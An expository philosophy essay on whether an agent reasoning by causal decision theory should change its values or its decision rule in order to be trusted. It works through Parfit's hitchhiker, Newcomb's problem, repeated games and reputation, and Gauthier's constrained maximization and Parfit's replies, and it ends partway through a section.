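# Causal Decision Theory and Trustworthiness: Should an Agent Change Its Values or Its Way of Deciding?

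## Why would others refuse to trust an agent that reasons causally?

According to causal decision theory (CDT), the rational act is the one whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s. Its main rival is evidential decision theory, according to which an agent should choose the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. Both theories apply to any agent, meaning anything that chooses acts based on its beliefs and aims, such as a person, a firm, or a computer program.

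An agent who follows CDT considers only what his acts will cause, so he keeps a promise while keeping it benefits him and breaks it once it no longer does. Other people can often predict this, and they refuse to deal with him. He may then lose far more from missed deals than he could gain by breaking any promise. If so, he has a reason to change, but it is not obvious whether he should change how he decides or what he wants.

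### How a causal agent chooses

Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a formula that Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972, in a letter to his fellow philosopher David Lewis:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) × U(A & Sᵢ)

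Here A is an act, and the Sᵢ are the states the world might be in, exactly one of which obtains. "A > Sᵢ" stands for the conditional "if the agent did A, then Sᵢ would obtain", and U(A & Sᵢ) is the utility of doing A in that state. The agent calculates the sum for each available act and chooses the act with the highest total.

The encyclopedia's example is a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose passing is worth 50 to him and the effort of studying is worth −5. He would pass with probability 0.8 if he studied and 0.4 if he did not. The expected value of studying is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × (−5) = 35, and the expected value of not studying is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 0 = 20, so he should study.

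An evidential decision theorist would instead use the probability of each state given that the agent does A. The two probabilities are equal in the student's case, but they differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. The causal decision theorist ignores that evidence.

Two features of the formula matter for promises. A past event that the agent knows about has the same probability whichever act he picks, so past favours cannot by themselves make one act better than another. The formula also leaves open what U contains, so a causal agent can be selfish, devoted to his children, or fond of keeping his word.

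### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example of a causal agent whom nobody will trust comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert, where the only other driver is a stranger. He offers her a great reward for a lift home, but he cannot pay until they arrive, so he can only promise it. He stipulates that he is transparent, meaning that a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies, and "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying her would be worse for him, so he would not do it. The stranger can therefore tell that he is lying when he promises to pay, and he spends the night in the desert.

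Later writers raised the stakes. In the version quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is about to die of thirst, the driver is an expert at reading faces, and the price is $100. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the price at $1,000, values the traveller's life at $1,000,000, and lets the driver detect lies with 99% accuracy. Smaller numbers are enough here. If the rescue is worth 100 to the traveller and paying as promised costs him 10, he ends up with 100 if he gets home and does not pay, 90 if he gets home and pays, and 0 if he stays in the desert. The drive uses some of the driver's time and fuel, so she would rather not make it for nothing. The two will never meet again and nobody else will hear what happened, which makes this a one-shot encounter.

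The reasoning runs backwards from the arrival.

1. The traveller is standing at his own door. He is home whether he pays or not, so paying gives him 90 and refusing gives him 100. A causal agent who cares only about the rescue and the money refuses.
2. Back in the desert, he can do this sum in advance. He therefore knows that he will refuse.
3. The driver asks whether he will pay. "Yes" would be a lie, and he cannot lie convincingly, so she finds out what he knows.
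4. The driver now compares an unpaid trip with no trip, and drives off. The traveller gets 0.

The traveller would gladly have settled for 90, and the driver would gladly have taken the reward, so both lose. The traveller's preferences stay the same throughout, and he does not suffer from weakness of will. Both at midnight and at the door, he prefers a free rescue to a paid one and a paid one to none. But by the time he gets home, his next act can affect only whether he pays, because he has already been rescued.

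Parfit rejects the suggestion that the traveller should just decide, in the desert, to pay, since deciding so would get him home. A man cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do, and this man knows that he never acts against his own interest. If he does manage to decide, he must have stopped believing that about himself, and Parfit adds the assumption that his new belief would be true. Without this assumption, a traveller who was honestly mistaken about himself could sincerely promise to pay, get his lift, and discover at the door that he would rather keep the money. He would get home without being trustworthy, that is, disposed to keep his word even when breaking it would be better for him.

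Wishing to pay does not help either. In the desert, the traveller may reasonably wish that he will turn out to be a man who pays, since 90 beats 0. But at the door he has already been rescued, and only the 10 is still at stake. A solemn oath, or a second promise to keep the first, would not change this. He needs either different incentives or a different way of deciding. If he could leave a watch worth 20 with the driver until he paid, refusing would cost him more than paying, and he would pay without any change of character. Leaving the watch would be a commitment, a step taken now to fix a later choice or change its incentives, but Parfit's traveller has no commitment to offer.

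### The same trouble without the desert

The traveller's choice at the door is one player's choice in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Suppose that cooperating gives the other player a benefit of 100 and reduces one's own payoff by 10. Each player's payoffs are then as follows.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
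|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 90 | −10 |
| **Defect** | 100 | 0 |

Each player gets 10 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so game theorists say that defecting dominates cooperating. But if both defect, they get 0 each, when they could have had 90 each if both had cooperated. The result is the same for any payoffs with the ranking T > R > P > S, where the letters stand for the temptation, reward, punishment and "sucker" payoffs.

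The hitchhiker's case is close to a version of this game in which the players take turns and the driver goes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses an example from David Hume to explain why the problem remains even when the second player can see that the first has cooperated. Two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each needs the other's help to harvest it. Neither has any kindness for the other. The first to be asked reasons that his neighbour, once helped, would have no motive to return the favour, so he stays at home, and both lose their harvests. A neighbour who has already been helped faces the same choice between 100 and 90 as the traveller at his door. Hume's farmer predicts that choice from what he knows his neighbour cares about, without reading his face.

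Another related case, and the one decision theorists argue about most, is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already predicted his choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that he would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that he would take both.

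A causal agent treats the contents of the opaque box as already fixed. Let p be the probability that it contains the million. Taking one box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so he takes both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, causal agents nearly always find the opaque box empty. An evidential decision theorist treats his choice as evidence about the prediction. He calculates an expected value of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so he takes one.

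In both cases another party predicts the agent's choice and acts on that prediction before the agent chooses, so the choice can't affect what that party did. The agent in Newcomb's problem hasn't seen inside the opaque box when he chooses, whereas the hitchhiker knows he is already home. Given that knowledge, the evidential agent would learn from his paying only that he was 10 poorer. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, he therefore refuses to pay, just as the causal agent does, and the driver leaves both in the desert. Causal reasoning alone doesn't explain the driver's refusal, since both agents treat the rescue as a fixed fact when deciding whether to pay.

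The match becomes exact if the second box is also transparent and the predictor fills it only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some philosophers would nonetheless pay the driver and take both boxes. They suggest that the cause may be the framing or the moral overtones of the desert case, where refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little faith. A more charitable reading is that these philosophers may care about gratitude and honesty but not about the predictor's feelings. If so, their answer is evidence about their values, but very little evidence about whether CDT is correct.

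### Appearing, acting and valuing

People often conflate three things when they talk about trust. An agent *appears* trustworthy when others expect him to keep his word. He *acts* trustworthily when he keeps it even though breaking it would benefit him more. He *values* trustworthiness when he wants to keep his word for its own sake.

Appearing trustworthy, valuing one's word, and actually paying can each occur without the others. A good swindler only appears trustworthy. An honest man who blushes at every stranger would have paid, but the driver takes his blush as a sign of lying and leaves him in the desert. Someone may value keeping his word a little, say at 4, and still refuse to pay after the ride, because paying is worth 94 to him and refusing is worth 100. An agent might also pay without valuing promises, because his rule for choosing acts recommends it. The driver wants the 10, but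 in the desert she can judge only by appearances.

How far others can rely on appearances depends on how well they can read an agent's dispositions, his standing tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations. In the philosopher David Gauthier's term, an agent is transparent if others can read his dispositions with certainty. He is translucent if they can read them better than by chance, and opaque if they cannot read them at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that nobody thinks human beings are fully transparent. But people predict one another well enough to count as translucent, and firms and countries that have to deliberate in public may be easier to read than individuals.

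Parfit's story does not depend on perfect transparency. Suppose the driver judges both honest and dishonest travellers correctly 99% of the time. A traveller who will not pay gets a lift 1% of the time, for an expected value of 0.01 × 100 = 1. A traveller who will pay has an expected value of 0.99 × 90 = 89.1. According to Arbital's online reference article *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver's judgement matters even if he is only fairly good at reading faces, as long as the traveller values the change in his chance of survival at more than the fare. If the traveller is opaque, the argument fails at the third step, because the driver cannot tell his "yes" from anyone else's.

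### Values and decision theory

What an agent wants for its own sake is distinct from the procedure he uses to choose an act based on his beliefs and wants. A change to either one could get the hitchhiker home.

Suppose first that he changes his values and comes to care about keeping his word, which he values at 15. At the door, paying is now worth 100 − 10 + 15 = 105 and refusing is worth 100, so he pays while still reasoning causally.

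Now suppose he still cares only about the rescue and the money, but changes his decision theory. His new rule is to carry out whichever plan he would have bound himself to beforehand if he could have. He would have bound himself to pay, so he pays. He gets nothing he wants from the payment itself, and he would be glad of an excuse not to make it. (He would also pay under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed.) A driver who could foresee only his conduct could not tell him apart from the man who cares about keeping his word.

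Parfit's phrase "never self-denying" describes both a person's values and his way of deciding, since he has self-interested wants and also weighs each act by what it will do for him. The Arbital article separates the two in an aside. It grants that most readers would pay because they are honest, then asks whether they would also survive as ideally selfish agents following whatever decision theory they think is correct. That question holds the values fixed and asks about the decision theory, but one can also hold the decision theory fixed and ask about the values.

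A causal agent need not see either change as a betrayal of his principles. Parfit argues that someone who accepts the self-interest theory of rationality, and who would do better with another disposition, has most reason to acquire it if he can, even though it will sometimes lead him to do what the theory counts as irrational. The theory gives him one aim, that his life go as well as possible, and being rational is not a second aim. Causal decision theorists can say something similar about Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, although taking one box is not rational. If the traveller became trustworthy before the driver looked at his face, that would cause her to stop for him, and a causal agent counts this like any other effect.

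He has three options. He can stay as he is, take the full 100 from anyone who misjudges him, and go without deals with people who judge him better. He can change his decision theory but keep his values, so that he pays even though he doesn't care about keeping his word. Or he can keep choosing by the causal effects of his acts but change his values, so that he also wants to keep his word.

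## When can it be trusted as it is, and when would it gain by changing?

The hitchhiker breaks his promise because paying brings him nothing once he is home. Most promises are different, because breaking them has consequences later. A shopkeeper who cheats a customer loses that customer, and a borrower who defaults finds it hard to borrow again. If keeping a promise has good enough later effects, a causal agent keeps it, and other people can rely on him as he is.

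### Repeated dealings

Suppose the traveller crosses the desert every month and always depends on the same driver. A lift is still worth 100 to him, and paying still costs him 10. The driver stops for him until he fails to pay once, and then never stops for him again.

His choice now depends on how much later trips matter to him. Economists express this with a discount factor, δ, the weight he gives to a payoff on the next trip relative to the same payoff today. It covers both his impatience and the chance that there will be no next trip. If he values a lift next month at 95% of a lift today, and has an 80% chance of needing one, δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

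Paying on this trip and every later one gives him

90 + 90δ + 90δ² + … = 90 / (1 − δ)

Refusing gives him 100 today and nothing afterwards. Paying is at least as good if 90 / (1 − δ) ≥ 100, which means δ ≥ 0.1. So even a traveller who thinks he has only a one-in-five chance of needing her again will pay, unless he is very impatient. For any benefit B and cost C, the condition is δ ≥ C/B. If paying cost him 50, δ would have to be at least 0.5.

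The traveller can have a reason to pay without caring about the driver or about keeping his word. If he didn't pay, she would refuse him future lifts, and CDT counts those refusals because his not paying would cause them. This depends on her policy, though. If she expected him to cheat whatever happened, she would never stop, and he would have no future lifts to protect. A high δ therefore makes honest dealing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

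There is also a limit to what she can safely entrust to him. If δ is 0.8, the later trips are worth 90 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 360 to him as he stands at the door. He will keep a single promise if doing so costs him less than 360, and break it if it costs more. In *Internet Capital* (2004), the political scientist Russell Hardin asks to whom you would sell your house if the buyer promised large monthly payments for twenty years and no court would enforce the contract. Few buyers would value their friendship with you as much as a free house.

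Hardin nevertheless thinks that most trust rests on the value of a continuing relationship. He calls this trust as encapsulated interest. I trust you because you want our dealings to continue, which gives you a reason to look after my interests. He grants that people sometimes trust someone for their moral commitments or character instead, but considers this much less common. He also points out that nobody can maintain vast numbers of such relationships, so encapsulated interest cannot govern our dealings with everyone.

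A causal agent can be trustworthy in Hardin's sense without changing anything about himself. Some writers deny that this is trust at all. The philosopher Lawrence Becker argues that it comes down to knowledge and power. *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a volume that Hardin edited, describes Becker's argument and replies that he over-simplifies. According to a 2004 review of the essay collection *Trust and Reciprocity*, the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi distinguishes assurance, where people cooperate out of their own interest, for instance because others could punish them, from trust, where they expect others to care what happens to them. In his terms, the monthly driver has assurance, which is enough for her but would be no use to a driver who will never see the traveller again.

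### Known endings

Repetition also fails if both parties know which deal will be the last. Suppose there will be exactly ten trips. On the tenth, the traveller has no later lifts to lose, so he won't pay, and the driver foresees this and won't stop. Nothing the traveller does on the ninth trip can then affect the tenth, so he won't pay on the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier trip, however many there are, so he never gets a lift.

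In experiments, however, people often cooperate for many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma whose length they know. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that selfish, rational players might do so too, provided that the second player thinks there is a small probability ε that the first can only play tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In their model, each player gets 0 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation. A player who defects against a cooperator gets a > 1, and the cooperator gets b < 0.

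Suppose the first player is in fact ordinary. If he ever defects when a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated, the second player learns that he is ordinary. The backward argument then applies, and both players get 0 in every remaining round. The second player can test him by cooperating until he first defects, and defecting from then on. She gets the sucker payoff at most once if he is ordinary, and 1 in every round if he plays tit-for-tat. With n rounds left, she can expect at least εn + b, so if n is large, even a slight chance that he plays tit-for-tat is worth testing. The first player would therefore lose a long run of cooperation by defecting early, so he imitates a tit-for-tat player for as long as more than (2a − 4b + 2ε)/ε rounds remain.

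If we divide the payoffs in the earlier table by 90 to fit this scale, a is about 1.11 and b about −0.11. With a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, the formula gives about 29 rounds, and with a 1% chance about 269. These figures don't depend on the length of the game, so in a thousand-round game with a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, the ordinary player acts like a tit-for-tat player for at least the first 970 rounds. Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose, and that in one example the players should defect only in the last round.

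Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which the second player has no doubt that the first is ordinary, but he is not sure that she knows. He keeps acting the part in the hope of deceiving her, and she pretends to be deceived because she gains from it too.

They also consider doubt about values, where each player thinks the other may enjoy cooperating with a cooperator and so would not want to defect against one. This doubt has weaker effects. Both players must have it, because if everyone knows that one of them has ordinary payoffs, both defect throughout. Even then, cooperation is only one of the possible equilibria, whereas doubt about whether a player follows tit-for-tat leads to some cooperation in every equilibrium if the game is long enough.

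Andreoni and Miller tested the theory directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well. Doubt about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that this happens even when the number of rounds is only slightly short of being common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, know that the other knows it, and so on.

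A causal agent with a reputation to protect can be reliable for a very long time. But his good behaviour depends on others thinking that he might be a different sort of agent, or at least on his believing that they might think so. It also weakens as he approaches his last deals before retirement, bankruptcy or emigration, and those deals may well be the largest.

### The sensible knave

If nobody discovers a breach, the agent loses no future deals. Hume, in the conclusion to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, describes a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is a good general policy but thinks that a particular act of dishonesty may add a good deal to his fortune without much harm to society. He therefore "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

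If his future dealings are worth 360, as before, and he would lose them all if he were found out, a breach with probability d of being discovered costs him 360d on average. He would cheat to save 10 only if d were below 10/360, or about 3%, but he would cheat to save 100 if d were below about 28%. He will therefore look almost perfectly honest in small matters, and his partners will learn very little from that about what he would do with a large sum in private.

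Hume admits that he cannot easily find an answer that would satisfy such a man. He says that honest people have too strong an aversion to treachery for profit to outweigh it, and that they prize their peace of mind. This explains why honest people don't become knaves, but it gives the knave no reason to be honest, since he lacks the aversion. Hume also observes that knaves tend to overreach. They mean to cheat in moderation, but they give in to a tempting occasion and lose their reputation for good. This is a fair warning to most humans, but an agent who estimates d accurately and keeps to his estimate is much less likely to make that mistake.

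Secrecy is harder in small communities. Hardin, following Hume, describes societies without government where everyone watches everyone else, so d is close to 1 and people gain little from theft. In a large society, most of our dealings are with people who can't monitor us. Hume thought such a society needed a government to make people follow the rules of property and promising.

### Contracts, deposits and hostages

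A court can make a causal agent reliable even towards a stranger. If it would order the traveller to pay the 10 he owes plus 20 in costs, refusing would leave him with 70 and paying would leave him with 90. A deposit, like the watch the traveller might have left with the driver, works without a court. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) recalls similar devices among the ancients, who exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass, and met in public places where a massacre would be harder to carry out.

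A driver who holds a large enough deposit doesn't need to judge from the traveller's face whether he will pay. But someone has to be able to tell whether the traveller kept his word, and impose the penalty if he didn't. Going to court over a fare of 10 may cost more than 10. A promise worth thousands needs a deposit worth thousands, and a traveller dying of thirst may own nothing that the driver could hold.

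A deposit can also reverse the problem, so that the traveller has to trust the driver. If he leaves a gold watch, she may prefer to keep it after he has paid. A family photograph that he treasures and she could never sell avoids this, since she has no motive to keep it. But it wouldn't compensate her if he didn't pay.

### When becoming trustworthy pays

Some valuable deals are made without witnesses or security, between people who won't deal with each other again. In these deals, a causal agent who cares only about his own gain breaks his word. Whether he would do better as a trustworthy agent depends on how well other people can tell trustworthy agents from untrustworthy ones.

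Say that others trust a trustworthy agent with probability p and an untrustworthy one with probability q. Being trusted brings a benefit B, and keeping the promise afterwards costs C. The trustworthy agent gets B − C whenever others trust him, and the untrustworthy agent gets the whole of B. If the change itself costs nothing, it pays when

p(B − C) > qB

Dividing by pB and rearranging gives C/B < 1 − q/p. The more often untrustworthy agents pass as honest, the smaller the sacrifice honesty requires must be relative to the benefit. The table gives expected payoffs for a benefit of 100.

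| p | q | Cost of keeping the promise | If trustworthy | If untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 | 81 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 50 | 45 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 80 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 54 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 20 | 48 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 45 | 50 |

With p at 0.9 and q at 0.2, becoming trustworthy roughly quadruples the hitchhiker's expected value, and still more than doubles it if keeping his word costs 50. He stops benefiting from the change when that cost reaches about 78, or about 17 if others are poor judges, with p at 0.6 and q at 0.5.

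In the last row, nobody can tell whether the agent is trustworthy. Trustworthy and untrustworthy agents then get the same number of offers, but only the trustworthy one loses C by accepting them. Since p(B − C) is less than pB whenever C is above zero, changing never benefits the agent, whether others trust nearly everybody or nearly nobody.

A very trusting community offers almost as little reason to change. Suppose most people are honest, so drivers stop for 98% of trustworthy travellers and for 92% of the others. A trustworthy traveller can expect 88.2 and an untrustworthy one 92. The drivers do distinguish between the two, but not often enough to make up for the fare. (David Gauthier worked out a condition for partly readable agents that takes the number of honest people into account.)

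An agent who changes permanently must add up the results over all the encounters he expects. He gains 61 per encounter on the numbers in the first row and loses 5 on those in the last, so one encounter with a good judge makes up for twelve with people who can't read him. He must also count what he loses by no longer committing secret breaches against people who would have trusted him anyway.

Adriani and Sonderegger (2013) argue in *Trust, Trustworthiness and the Consensus Effect* that trustworthy people can do as well as opportunists even if nobody can tell them apart. In their model, two people meet once, and neither can see the other's type. One decides whether to enter a deal, and the other decides whether to cheat. Opportunists do better in the second role because they cheat whenever they can. But people are unsure how many others are trustworthy, and each reasonably treats their own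 type as one piece of evidence. Trustworthy people are therefore more hopeful about strangers and enter more deals. If enough strangers are honest, the extra deals can offset what trustworthy people lose by not cheating, and the two types can coexist in the long run. A population of only opportunists is also stable.

This is an advantage of trusting others, and an agent can have it without being trustworthy himself. It also gives a causal agent little reason to change, because making himself honest on purpose would show him only that he could do it, while simply finding himself honest would tell him something about the population he comes from.

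### Why the causal agent chooses the change

An agent can follow CDT and still choose to become trustworthy when doing so has the higher expected value, because becoming trustworthy would cause the driver to stop. In Stalnaker's formula, the relevant conditionals are "if he became trustworthy, she would stop", with probability 0.9, and "if he stayed as he is, she would stop", with probability 0.2. The traveller therefore expects 81 from changing and 20 from staying as he is. The 81 is net of the 10 he will later pay, which he regards as a cost, like the price of a ticket.

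The same formula still recommends refusing once he is at his door, but that recommendation is about a different act at a different time. Parfit adds in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that nobody in this position can do what is best for himself in every act. If he breaks each promise he would gain by breaking, he has failed to do something that would have benefited him more, which is to acquire the disposition to keep his promises. Parfit and Gauthier disagree about whether keeping the promise is then rational.

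The order of events matters. If the driver had decided whether to stop based on a photograph taken last week, becoming trustworthy today could not cause her to stop, so a causal agent would see no reason to change.

### Why not just pretend?

Parfit points out that it would be better still to seem trustworthy while remaining prudent (straightforwardly self-interested, in his usage). Suppose the traveller could learn to feign honesty well enough that drivers stopped for him with probability r. He would get rB on average, so pretending would be better than being honest whenever r is greater than p(B − C)/B. With p at 0.9 and a cost of 10, he would have to succeed more than 81% of the time. With a cost of 50, he would have to succeed more than 45% of the time. Honesty can therefore be the better choice even when deceit is possible, but only if deceit fails fairly often, and it must fail more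 often as the cost of honesty rises.

Gauthier first replied that we are too translucent to hide our intentions reliably. He later gave up the claim that we can't deceive others, and suggested that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely might still outweigh the drawbacks. Parfit asks what those benefits could be for someone who would get away with insincerity. Peace of mind could be one, but he thinks it is too small to support Gauthier's argument. I think Parfit is right about an agent who cares only about the rescue and the money, because such an agent has no guilty conscience to avoid.

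An agent can pretend to have a disposition unless other people respond to something he can't produce without it. In an example from Parfit, which concerns threats rather than trust, a man facing a robber takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Pretending to be insane would be safer, but Parfit supposes that the robber watches him drink the drug, or that it leaves a characteristic look in his eyes. An agent who wants others to trust him likewise needs either witnesses to the change or a sign he can't fake. A person's blush may be such a sign if he can't control it, and a program might let others inspect its code.

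The disposition must also last until the promise falls due. Parfit observes that Gauthier's argument shows at most that being trustworthy benefits us while we are negotiating. If we can break a promise secretly and quickly, it would be better to lose the disposition for just long enough to do so. A traveller who was sincerely trustworthy in the desert and selfish again at his door would get 0.9 × 100 = 90, against 81 for one who stayed trustworthy. No driver could catch him by reading his face, because at midnight he would be telling the truth about what he intended. She would have to know whether he could change back, and if she knew he could and would, she would have no reason to stop.

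## Can it become trustworthy by adopting a different rule of choice?

The driver wants a passenger who will pay even when paying costs him 10 and brings him nothing. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that a self-interested agent can become such a passenger by changing the rule he uses to choose, without coming to care about promises. Gauthier also argued that someone who keeps a costly promise under the new rule acts rationally.

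These are separate claims. Others might trust an agent because he follows the rule, even though it might be irrational for him to follow it once they have trusted him. Most of the critics discussed below accept that readable agents could gain trust in this way, but deny that a man who then pays at his door, for no further benefit, acts rationally.

### Gauthier's argument

Gauthier calls an agent who always picks the act with the highest expected utility a straightforward maximizer. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people he believes are also constrained maximizers, even when defecting would benefit him more, and otherwise defects.

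1. A rational agent maximizes his expected utility, which measures how well he satisfies his own considered preferences. Gauthier does not assume that he cares about anyone else.
2. He can alter the way he makes decisions. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, describes this as an assumption that human decision-making is "plastic".
3. Each person does better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.
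4. Agents are translucent, so others are more likely to take someone for a constrained maximizer if he really is one.
5. Rational people hold back from cheating only those whom they expect to hold back in return.
6. A constrained maximizer therefore gets more chances to cooperate. If these are worth more than the gains he forgoes and the losses he suffers from cheats, constrained maximization is the disposition that maximizes his utility.
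7. An act is rational if it expresses a disposition that maximizes utility. It is therefore rational for him to cooperate, even in a one-shot encounter where defecting would pay more.

A causal agent could accept the argument up to the claim that constrained maximization is the best disposition to have. It could not accept the final step, which is to judge an act by the disposition behind it instead of by the act's own effects.

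MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, explains why the disposition has to be conditional. Someone who always defects gets no cooperation from people who can tell he will defect, while every cheat he meets can exploit someone who always cooperates. The most profitable disposition makes its owner cooperate only when this induces the other person to cooperate, and leaves him free to defect otherwise.

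Taken literally, that would let him cheat anyone who would have cooperated with him regardless, such as a driver who gives lifts to everybody. The philosopher Peter Danielson, who modelled such dispositions with simulated agents, distinguishes a conditional cooperator, who spares these innocents, from a reciprocal cooperator, who exploits them. If everyone is transparent, the reciprocal cooperator does better. But telling an innocent from a conditional cooperator takes effort. Murray, who defends a contractarian account of morality, applies Danielson's estimates of this effort to a mixed population, in which conditional cooperators score 50.5, reciprocal cooperators 49 and straightforward maximizers 42. Danielson admits that he made up the estimates, so the conditional cooperators' narrow lead means little. An agent who chose his disposition purely out of self-interest might still be trustworthy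 only towards people who would otherwise refuse to deal with him.

### How well must they recognize one another?

Gauthier works out the sixth step with payoffs of 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection, and 0 for being exploited. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward maximizer fails to recognize him, cooperates, and is exploited.

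A constrained maximizer meets another with probability r, and they each get an extra 1/3 if they recognize each other. He meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − r, and loses 1/3 if the other takes him in. His expected utility is

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

A straightforward maximizer gets more than 1/3 only when he fools a constrained one, which is worth an extra 2/3 to him. His expected utility is

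1/3 + 2rq/3

The constrained maximizer does better if rp > (1 + r)q, or

p/q > (r + 1)/r

This matches the condition in Gauthier's book. In his example, the population is divided equally between the two types, and p/q must be greater than 3. If constrained maximizers cooperate in two-thirds of their meetings with each other and avoid exploitation in four-fifths of their meetings with straightforward maximizers, p/q is about 3.3. Constrained maximizers then expect a payoff of about 0.411 per encounter, and straightforward maximizers expect 0.400.

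The margin is thin partly because honest agents give up a lot under Gauthier's payoffs. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma (100, 90, 0 and −10), the same derivation gives p/q > 1 + 1/(9r), which is much easier to satisfy.

| Share of constrained maximizers | p/q must exceed (Gauthier's payoffs) | p/q must exceed (100, 90, 0, −10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 2.11 |
| 25% | 5 | 1.44 |
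| 50% | 3 | 1.22 |
| 75% | 2.33 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 2.11 | 1.12 |

Constrained maximizers do better the more of them there are, because they have more partners and meet fewer cheats. An agent deciding whether to become one therefore needs to know r, their share of the population. The derivation treats r as fixed, but if everyone chooses a disposition at once, r depends on what they choose. With Gauthier's figures of two-thirds and one-fifth, an agent does better as a constrained maximizer only if more than about 43% of the population already are. Below that, straightforward maximizers do better, so in a population with no constrained maximizers, no one has a reason to become one.

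Franssen (1994) makes a related criticism in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. He improves the model to allow for accidental exploitation and works out which values the translucency figures can take. He then argues that it fails as an account of strategic choice, since it may fit only a single agent joining a population of simple rule-followers who do not choose rationally. The objection matters a good deal for Gauthier, who wanted to show that rational agents in general would become moral, but less for a lone causal agent among people whose characters are largely settled, which is roughly the traveller's position.

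A traveller who always keeps his word also has a bargaining problem. If the driver can see that he will pay whatever he promises, she can ask for 95 and leave him with 5. Gauthier answers that a rational agent refuses unfair terms, even terms that would leave him better off than no deal, because people who accept them encourage others to be greedy. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman object, as Koons describes it, that one person's refusals lose him deals but do little to discourage greed in general, so he would do better to accept unfair terms and let others refuse. Koons proposes that honest agents should also refuse to deal with those who accept unfair terms, with those who deal with them, and so on. His calculations suggest that nobody would then gain by relaxing the policy, but only if enough people already follow it.

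### When the disposition turns against its owner

Parfit grants for the sake of argument that we are too translucent to deceive others, and so that trustworthiness may be the best disposition to have. He attacks the claim that it must then be rational to act on it. In its earliest form, Gauthier's view was

(A) If we acquired a disposition because we reasonably believed that doing so would make our lives go better, it is rational to act on it.

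Parfit tests this by imagining himself on a desert island with one other person, where both are transparent. The other man becomes a threat-fulfiller and tries to enslave Parfit by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. Parfit can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, since nobody gains by threatening someone who visibly ignores threats. He becomes one. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other man threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit gives him a coconut. According to (A), it is rational for Parfit to keep the coconut and die.

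Gauthier at first accepted this. He later moved to

(B) If we have reason to believe that acquiring a disposition did make our lives go better, it is rational to act on it.

Once the fatal threat arrives, Parfit no longer has reason to believe that becoming a threat-ignorer was good for him, so he may hand over the coconut. Parfit therefore changes the story so that he would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps by obeying an order that would have killed him. The disposition has then been good for him on the whole, even if it kills him today, and (B) again implies that he should ignore the threat. He also supposes that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. It would now be rational for him to get rid of the disposition if he could. Parfit argues that Gauthier must agree, because a tendency to lose dispositions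 when they become disastrous is itself advantageous. It is hard to see why it would be rational to act on a disposition that it is irrational to keep.

Gauthier observes that if Parfit had learned to ignore all threats except disastrous ones, his disposition might have been less useful to begin with, since a threatener could look for the exception. Parfit adds that if we allow an exception for disastrous threats, we must allow a similar one for promises, and Gauthier cannot accept that.

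The remaining option is

(C) If we have reason to believe that having a disposition is now making our lives go better, it is rational to act on it.

Parfit can then give up the coconut in every version of the story. But the traveller can also keep his money. His trustworthiness benefited him while the driver was reading his face, but once he is at the door it no longer benefits him and costs him 10. Parfit allows that (C) would support keeping a promise if we were negotiating another agreement at the same time, but the traveller is not negotiating one.

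Gauthier later described his options as three levels of commitment to a disposition. The strongest is (A), and the weakest is something like (C). The three levels have the following results.

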